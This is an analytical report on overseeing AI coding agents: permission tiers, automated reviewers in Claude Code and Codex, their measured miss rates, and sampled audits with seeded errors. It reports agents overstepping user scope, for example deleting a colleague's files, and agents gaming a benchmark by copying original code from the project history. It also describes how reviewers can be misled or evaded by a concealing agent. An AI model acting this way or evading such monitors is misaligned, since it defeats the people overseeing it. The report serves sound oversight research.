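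In a small test with simulated developers, Hedwig checked in on 6 of 11 changes for a cautious developer and 4 of 11 for a permissive one, so the learned difference was modest. The larger problem is that Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as sufficient evidence that a developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so many of them would probably reach that rate whether or not they read what they approve.

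A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1% of a certain kind of action were harmful, a run of 100 would still have a 37% chance of including no harmful ones. It takes about 300 harmless actions in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Under the escalation rule, the permanent deletion in the example should run without review only if fewer than 1 in 4,000 such deletions would be harmful, and reaching the same confidence about that rate would take about 12,000 harmless deletions in a row. Few users will see that many, so for actions that could cause very large losses, a backup is a much better reason to lower the tier than a good track record.

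## Automated reviewers in place of the person

In a tiered system, a person still decides every action in the ask tier. An automated reviewer is a model or program, separate from the agent, that allows or blocks most of these actions itself and passes only a few to a person. Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review feature of OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples.

### How auto mode judges an action

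When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code works through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation. With some exceptions, the first step that applies decides what happens:

1. If the action matches one of the user's standing rules, Claude Code follows the rule and runs the action, blocks it or asks the user.
2. If the action only reads information or edits a file in the project folder, it runs.
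3. Anything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a second model called the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach.

Auto mode suspends standing rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Narrower rules still apply, and they can let risky commands skip the classifier. In the auth.ts task, the reads and the edit would run at step 2, and the classifier would check both test runs. But if the user had ever answered "don't ask again" for `npm test`, the classifier would check nothing in the task, not even the riskier second test run. Anthropic offers a setting that prevents this by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier.

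The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions, except simple reads. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of actions, because a file or web page might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Without the explanations and results, the classifier lacks context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

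The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same action at greater length and makes the final decision.

The user can lift some blocks with a clear instruction. For example, the classifier normally blocks a force push, which overwrites the history of shared code. It allows one if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". An instruction cannot lift other blocks, such as the default block on sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

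After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees ordinary prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. At Anthropic's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 safe actions, so a session that reaches the limit probably has a more specific problem. Anthropic's documentation suggests that in such cases the classifier usually lacks information about the user's systems.

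Auto mode removes the approval prompts, and it also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The agent therefore has fewer opportunities to find out what the user wants.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

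Auto mode became the default in Claude Code in August. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans, so it now reaches people who aren't programmers. Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

Within seven months, auto mode, a tool for people who would otherwise have had no checks, became the default for people who might have been checking carefully. Anthropic justifies this by comparing auto mode with an average user. Its paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. That comparison is a reasonable way to choose a default, but a careful reviewer can't use it to decide whether to switch. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions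 in auto mode than under the previous default.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies more on containment. It runs most actions inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside it, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file in another folder. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a separate reviewer agent. It changes only who reviews the request and doesn't expand what the sandbox allows, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

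*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. At that rate, the twenty agents in the earlier example, which sent 600 requests an hour, would interrupt a person two or three times an hour. An automated reviewer can therefore solve the capacity problem if its decisions are good enough.

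The Codex reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
| Agent's messages to the user | Removed | Included |
| Results of earlier actions | Removed | Included |
| Further checks by the reviewer | None described | Can look things up without changing anything |
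| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

A Codex user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users overrule that type of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review can't be relied on to stop an agent that hides its intentions. Such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or cause damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

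### What the developers' tests found

Both companies tested their reviewers on actions that should have been blocked:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach from Anthropic employees' sessions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after changes |
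| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection attacks of three types | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, because the agents were trying to do what their users had asked. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that someone flagged later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

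In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Anthropic also accepted missing more harmful actions in return for fewer interruptions. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the overreach and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage raised the share of overreach missed to 17% and cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%. For every 1,000 ordinary actions and 10 harmful ones, the second stage avoids 81 mistaken blocks and lets through about one more harmful action.

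Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated auto mode caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures also include the attacks Apollo had shared, and Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

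For OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had also approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks safe requests, but only if the users were right. If some users approved harmful requests without reading them, agreeing with those users would count in Auto-review's favour. The miss rate for prompt injection also depends on which attacks are counted, rising from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

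Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

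This comparison can't show that auto mode caused less harm. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, where mistakes are more likely to be serious. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, the percentages would mean about six harmful sessions under manual approval and seven in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and the grading model may have made mistakes.

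In another test, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds, while auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent.

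### An outside test with incomplete instructions

The developers' results look much worse when users don't say exactly what an agent may change. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task makes the user's goal clear but leaves out something important, such as which files the agent may delete. An answer key defines what the agent was allowed to change.

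Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. For example, when the usual deletion command was unavailable, agents edited the project's records directly. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the violations, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions.

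*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the violations, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Of the 143 violations, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but didn't say to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

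Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Violations missed, original request | Violations missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
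| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers weren't just becoming stricter. Using a stronger model without stating the limits did not reliably help. In Claude Code, a stronger model reduced misses from ten to one of the 24 violations, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

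Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In a repeat of all the tasks with the added sentence, no agent proposed a violation. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. On these tasks, clear instructions prevented more harm than the reviewers did.

However, Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the missing limits themselves, and Yan's experiment suggests that people find it hard to write good rules in advance. AmPermBench is ambiguous by design, so the miss rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they are consistent with the low catch rate for auto mode in *Options, Not Clicks*. Automated reviewers are much better at stopping obviously dangerous commands than at working out what a user meant.

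Automated reviewers still make some errors when the limits are clear. In one run, the Codex reviewer rated 30 violations as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. It often explained that the action was small or easy to undo. Approving actions for those reasons may be a sensible way to prevent serious harm, but it doesn't respect the user's instructions.

### What the reviewer should read

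Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, September 2026) found a different problem. They had five language models review restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, each with several requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the violation. The models saw either no account of how the recommendation was made or one of three that claimed increasingly thorough checking.

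With the detailed account, misses fell from 1.4% to 0%, but false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The models told good recommendations from bad ones about as well as before, but they were more inclined to reject both. Some required proof of every claim and rejected correct work when they didn't find it. The two Claude models changed much less than the other three.

Whether the detailed account is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of the two errors. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong:

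- With no account, the models miss 7 wrong recommendations (1.4% of 500) and reject 195 correct ones (39% of 500).
- With the detailed account, they miss none and reject 300 correct ones (60% of 500).

The account avoids 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does more than 105 ÷ 7 = 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Agents are usually wrong less than half the time. If only 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, the same error rates would mean 0.14 fewer misses and about 208 more false alarms, so a miss would have to cost almost 1,500 times as much as a false alarm for the trade to break even. If each false alarm took €0.50 of someone's time, as in the earlier example, a miss would have to cost about €750. Losing a customer database would cost more than that, but most mistakes would not.

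Chen and colleagues tested recommendations where the decisive evidence was easy to see, so their results don't show whether a persuasive account could hide a subtler error. Still, their findings and Anthropic's concern about persuasion are both reasons to withhold the agent's account of its own work from the reviewer.

When Yang and colleagues gave a common set of models the results of the agent's actions as well as clear limits, misses fell from 9% to 2%. A command to cancel a job may identify it only by number, so the reviewer needs the earlier results to see whose job it is. But including those results exposes the reviewer to any instructions planted in them, a risk that Yang and colleagues did not test.

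### Can software take over inspection?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that software can take over most human inspection of finished code. Much of the argument would also apply to approving agents' actions. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and feedback often takes more than a day. Monperrus thinks having people review all the code that agents write is a dead end, because the queue grows as agents speed up and reviewers approve whatever looks plausible. The paper instead proposes that an independent agent review each change and that people step in when that agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

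The criticism of human review has good support, for instance from Wu and colleagues' survey of developers. The claim that agents can already replace human review has weaker support. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents' ability to fix known bugs, which is different from noticing unknown ones. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 violations in three runs.

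A major objection is that the agent and its reviewer may share blind spots, particularly if they come from the same family of models. Monperrus acknowledges this and suggests using several independent reviewers and specialised models for security. If two reviewers each missed 10% of harmful actions, both would miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if their blind spots were identical. The benefit of adding a reviewer therefore depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the others, which a vendor's overall miss rate doesn't measure.

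*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how layers of automated checking failed on a healthcare platform. A person without formal training in software engineering used agents to build and review the platform. Some monitors checked that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another monitor mistook legitimate work for a fault and disrupted the service by repeatedly trying to repair it. The building and reviewing agents used the same model family, so they could have shared blind spots, but these failures had simpler causes. A single project can't show how common such failures are.

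The need for good monitoring is also growing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

Another objection is that vendors largely evaluate their own reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the tests above, and both benefit when their agents interrupt users less. Commercial pressure can also affect what a reviewer catches. OpenAI says it accepted a modest reduction in the share of problems its code reviewer finds, because users bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. That trade-off is legitimate, but a vendor may weigh missed problems against false alarms differently than its users would. Auto mode is also harder for outsiders to test than Auto-review, because Anthropic has not released its source code and OpenAI has.

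It is also unclear who is responsible when an automated reviewer makes a mistake. Monperrus accepts that automated approval leaves a gap in accountability and would keep human approval where a named person must answer for the code. In everyday use, responsibility seems to stay with the user. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Faas and colleagues warn about giving people responsibility without influence, and their warning applies even more strongly when the user never saw the action.

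### The work left to people

Someone still has to set the boundaries. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the places where its code is already stored, so an organisation has to list its other trusted systems and say which data is sensitive. OpenAI similarly lists websites that Codex may always or never contact when its own staff use it. Small mistakes in these settings can weaken protection. If a Claude Code user writes a custom list of absolute prohibitions and forgets to include the defaults, the built-in rule against leaking data no longer applies. A rule meant to require approval before every `git push` also misses the same command written slightly differently.

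People also decide the cases that the reviewer doesn't settle, and some keep certain decisions for themselves. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when working on live systems. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical test in which a team of AI agents judged how urgently patients needed care, and feedback from clinicians raised the team's accuracy from 40% to 60%. Human judgement can still improve the result, at least when the person is an expert.

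Habituation could return when users decide whether to overrule a block. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, then at the error rates Anthropic measured, auto mode would correctly block about eight of them and mistakenly block about 40 safe actions. Users would therefore usually be right to overrule a block, and might learn to overrule the next one without reading it.

Someone also has to check the automated reviewer. The person in Ferris and Bonilla's case recreated past failures to see whether the checks would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla also recommend confirming that each check has run, keeping missing results visible, and limiting what a check can do if it is wrong. A new model may make different mistakes, and auto mode's default classifier has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 since Anthropic published the classifier's error rates.

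The results of such a test depend on where its instructions are placed. When *Ajar* (2026) gave the test instructions as ordinary user messages, auto mode allowed every action. To get meaningful results, it had to put them in the agent's background settings, so that the action no longer looked like something the user had requested.

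## Reviewing a sample and auditing afterwards

Sorting actions into tiers and using automated reviewers both produce mistakes, and nobody can reread everything the agents did to find them. In sampled review, a person inspects a chosen fraction of the actions, usually after they have run. Unlike approval prompts, a sample can be used to estimate how often agents err across all their actions, including those that ran without a prompt. It can also show whether harmful actions are getting into the low-risk tier or past the automated reviewer. But sampled review can't stop an action outside the sample.

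### How many actions to sample

Suppose a share *p* of all actions is harmful and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of about 3,000 actions has a 95% chance of including a harmful one. The auditor also has to notice it. If auditors noticed only 13.6% of harmful actions, they would need to review about 22,000 actions for a 95% chance of noticing one. The 13.6% figure is only an illustration, because it comes from Anthropic's testers answering approval prompts, not from audits. Someone whose whole job is to inspect finished actions would probably notice more.

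In the earlier example, twenty agents sent 600 requests an hour, or 96,000 in a month of twenty eight-hour days. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 800 hours, while a sample of 3,000 would take 25 hours and one of 22,000 would take 183. The sample size needed depends on how rare harm is and hardly at all on the total number of actions, so 3,000 would still be enough if the number of agents doubled. This is the main reason to think sampled review can scale where per-action approval can't. But the number of harmful actions outside the sample grows with the number of agents. If 96 of the month's actions were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would include about three and leave 93 unreviewed. With twice as many agents and the same rate of harm, 189 harmful actions would go unreviewed.

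Audits can be fast once the auditor knows the context. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists each checked 20 runs by research agents, with about 155 actions and 286 factual claims per run. Checking all 20 runs took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item. But the specialists first read each run in full. An auditor checking 3,000 actions from 3,000 different runs would have to work out the context every time.

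Sampling whole runs saves that effort but gives less information, because errors cluster. Suppose each run has 100 actions, and one run in 100 contains ten harmful actions. The overall rate is still one harmful action in 1,000. Thirty runs also contain 3,000 actions, but they have only a 26% chance of including a bad run. The auditor would need about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

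In a simple random sample, every action is equally likely to be chosen. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but a noisy one when errors are rare. If an auditor finds three harmful actions among 3,000 sampled actions, the best estimate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%.

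A stratified sample divides the actions into groups, such as risk tiers, and draws from each group separately. The auditor can then look harder where harm is more likely. Suppose the agents took 100,000 actions in a month and the auditor has time for 1,000:

| | Low-risk tier | High-risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the month | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Actions sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful actions found | 1 | 20 |
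| Actions that each sampled one represents | 180 | 20 |
| Estimated harmful actions in the tier | 180 | 400 |

The auditor found 21 harmful actions in the sample of 1,000, but that 2.1% overstates the overall rate because the sample contains a disproportionate number of high-risk actions. Multiplying each harmful action by the number of actions it represents gives an estimated 580 harmful actions among all 100,000, or 0.58%.

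The sample must always include some low-risk actions. In the example, an auditor who looked only at the high-risk tier would miss 180 of the estimated 580 harmful actions and have no evidence that the low-risk tier contained any. The estimate of 180 is very uncertain because it is based on one harmful action found in the sample, and the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 1,000. An organisation that wants to know whether its low-risk tier is safe should therefore draw more of its sample from that tier, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

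Risk-weighted sampling gives each action its own chance of selection. If a payment has a one-in-five chance, each harmful payment in the sample counts as five, and if a file edit has a one-in-1,000 chance, each harmful edit counts as 1,000. This works well when the risk scores are good, but bad scores can leave a type of action that causes a lot of harm with almost no chance of selection. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how a few cases then carry enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. Most samples would miss the dangerous type and give an estimate that is too low, while the occasional sample that included it would give one that is far too high. No weighting can correct for an action that has no chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring* combines the two methods, using groups to guard against bad scores and weights to concentrate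 effort within each group.

The same arithmetic can test an automated reviewer. Suppose it blocks 50 of 10,000 actions, and a person checks all 50 and finds that eight were harmful. The person then samples 1,000 of the 9,950 allowed actions and finds one harmful action, which suggests there are about ten among all those allowed. The reviewer has therefore caught an estimated eight of 18 harmful actions, or 44%. Because the sample contained only one harmful action, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 97%, and a useful estimate would need a larger sample. Still, this method covers mistakes that nobody reported, unlike Anthropic's test of auto mode on known cases of overreach.

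An auditor who wants to find problems rather than measure how common they are can do better than a random sample. In *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), reviewers could check only a fifth of a system's answers. Checking a random fifth left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, while checking the fifth with the highest risk scores left 60.5%. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) instead compared groups of agents and sent a person the actions that were unusually common in one group. In three tests, the reviewer reached a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, compared with 6, 29 and 91 under random sampling.

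One of the problems was new. On a coding benchmark that asks agents to rewrite deleted code, some agents had been copying the original from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, one model's score (MiniMax-M2.5) fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. An AI judge classified a similar action from another benchmark as routine until Zhong and colleagues told it what to look for, which is a good argument for keeping people in the audit. But the method depends on a difference between groups, so it could miss a mistake that every agent makes equally often, and it was tested on problems that were fairly common. It also doesn't produce an error rate, so an organisation still needs a random portion to estimate one.

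### Testing the auditor with seeded errors

A second person can easily correct an auditor's false alarms by checking the few actions marked as harmful, but this check does not reveal the harmful actions that the auditor missed. An organisation can estimate how many were missed by adding known faults, called seeded errors, to the items under review. In an audit, these can be invented log entries, so nothing harmful has to run.

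Suppose an auditor reviews 3,000 real actions and finds 12 harmful ones, a measured rate of 0.4%. The organisation has also planted 50 errors, and the auditor notices 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If the auditor catches real errors equally often, then:

corrected rate = measured rate ÷ catch rate = 0.4% ÷ 0.6 = 0.67%

The real actions therefore probably included about 20 harmful ones, of which the auditor missed eight. With only 50 seeded errors, the catch rate itself could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, which alone puts the corrected rate between 0.54% and 0.88%. If nobody double-checks the finds, the false-alarm rate has to come into the formula too:

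corrected rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the auditor wrongly marked 0.2% of safe actions as harmful, the corrected rate would fall from 0.67% to 0.33%. When harm is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that half of the actions an auditor reports as harmful are safe.

The correction is accurate only if the auditor catches seeded errors at the same rate as real ones. If the auditor catches 60% of seeded errors but only 30% of real errors, because the real ones are subtler, the true error rate is 1.33%, twice the corrected figure.

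Seeding errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure, because it makes faults less rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people judged whether images of blood cells showed cancer. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of those whether they had been right. One in five of the other images showed a cancerous cell. When the proportion was the same among the images with known answers, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. They missed fewer when half of the images with known answers were cancerous, but they raised more false alarms.

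Frequent seeded errors may therefore make an auditor more alert as well as measure how alert they are. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues, and reviewing the planted items takes time. If a third of the items are planted, an auditor has to make 1,500 judgements to review 1,000 real actions.

Adding auditors does not always solve the problem. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people missed 51% of cancerous cells when those made up 10% of the images. Because individuals missed more than half of these cells, majority votes missed even more as more people voted. In the field experiment, majority votes of nine people missed 28% when one known image in five was cancerous. Asking people for a probability and correcting their answers using the known images cut this to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Auditors of agents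 could also give probabilities, but nobody has shown that this would help them too.

### Fictional threats in airport luggage

The fictional threats that airports insert into X-rays of luggage are seeded errors too. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these insertions from one European airport over four years. The software was set to insert a threat into 2.9% of images, and it immediately showed the 728 screeners whether they had caught one.

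Buser and colleagues first asked how many inserted threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, the minimum for a rough comparison, required 93 inserted threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The number rose because average scores approached 90%, leaving little room for screeners to differ. A reliability of 0.9, desirable when a score has consequences for the screener, required 357 to 728.

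They then compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on inserted threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so the inserted images measure a relevant skill. But screeners caught more of the inserted threats than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against reading a score of 90% as a 90% catch rate for real threats. The study covers one airport and has no data on false alarms.

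Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images. They considered 34% unrealistic in some way, for instance because the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. Missed threats made up a quarter of the images in the sample but only about 10% in practice, so the researchers weighted the ratings to correct for the difference.

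Errors seeded into agents' sessions could have the same weakness. A planted command to delete the whole disk would stand out in a session about fixing one test, so catching it would be weak evidence that the auditor would notice private rows in report.csv. Errors copied from real incidents would probably be harder to recognise as plants.

### Limits on load and tests of the oversight

According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU also limits airport screeners to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over a session. The rule is a precedent for limiting reviewers' load, but it doesn't show that 20 minutes is the right limit for people auditing agents.

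*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, proposes a maximum load for each reviewer that depends on the risk tier and time period. It also proposes that organisations track how many seeded errors reviewers catch, how fast they work and how often they overrule the agent. Speed alone is ambiguous. A reviewer who gets faster may have gained experience if they still catch the seeded errors, but if they catch fewer, they are overloaded or have stopped reading.

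The framework also proposes tests of the oversight itself, such as adding invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses to the stream of approval requests. For cases from past activity, reviewers first establish the right answer with plenty of time and resources, and the organisation then checks whether people working at the normal pace reach it too. The difference shows how many errors people miss because of the workload.

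In another test, reviewers receive a sample of finished workflows and have to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation measures their accuracy and speed. This would show whether people can follow the logs even when they are complete, a problem that seeded errors might not expose. The framework also recommends reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. These proposals are reasonable, but the framework doesn't report results from an organisation that has tried them.

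### Audits of agents so far

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned agents' work to either sampled audits or per-action approval and compared the harm that followed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that nearly all the research it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Auditing also seems uncommon, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

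AI companies' own accounts suggest that people read very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), includes figures on internal use. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most 0.0001% of all the records. At OpenAI, 0.001% to 0.01% of coding sessions reach a human reviewer.

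How the records are selected matters more than the tiny percentages. All 50 come from those the monitors flagged, so people can't learn from them what the monitors missed. If people instead read 50 random records a week, and one in 1,000 contained a serious problem, they would have a 5% chance of drawing at least one such record in any week and a 93% chance over a year. That is slow, and flagged records are a better place to look for problems, but spending some of the time on random records would provide a check on the monitors.

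Nobody has published a test of how reliably people review these records either. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of this human review, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. They propose that AI companies report the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss.

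Researchers have published a few small audits of their own agents. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used agents to select and summarise scientific papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each of three steps as a sanity check. A second agent audited another 30 papers and found no wrong numbers in the data taken from them, but a sample that small can't rule out errors in the data from up to about 10% of papers. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) was more thorough. Experts reviewed 3,487 of 34,767 steps to check labels that an AI system had assigned, drawing at least one run from every combination of model, instructions and scenario. These audits tested research data, so they don't show whether auditing prevents harm in everyday use.

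*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes also using sampling to find out whether anyone understands the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible for up to 90 minutes, without letting them use AI to answer. If they could not explain it, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, the auditor would need 17 random audits if people failed to understand a quarter of their projects, and 90 if they failed to understand 5%. The proposal is untested, but unlike counting harmful actions, it addresses responsibility.

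### Harm that an audit finds too late

An audit after an irreversible action can't undo it. Reviewing the sample before the actions run would stop the harmful ones in it, but a sample of 3,000 out of 96,000 actions would miss about 97% of the harmful ones. Sampling therefore can't replace asking a person to approve irreversible actions that could cause a large loss. It can show that some of those actions are in the wrong tier, and an audit after the work is finished but before its release, as Bodkin and colleagues suggest, can catch problems before they affect the public.

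Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to assess agents while the agents are working, because reviewing outputs misses too many errors. Their argument is a good reason to audit the record of actions as well as the result. It doesn't show that people catch more errors in real time, and most of the experiments on live approval give little reason to assume they do.

Delay also matters for harm that someone could still limit. On average, the number of harmful actions that run before an auditor notices one is:

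1 ÷ (share of actions sampled × catch rate)

With a 3% sample and a 60% catch rate, an agent would take about 56 harmful actions, on average, before an auditor caught one. At the example's rate of 4.8 a day, that would take almost twelve working days, plus the time before the auditor reads the sample. Even a quick discovery may not lead to quick action, so an audit also needs someone with the authority and the means to stop the agent. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

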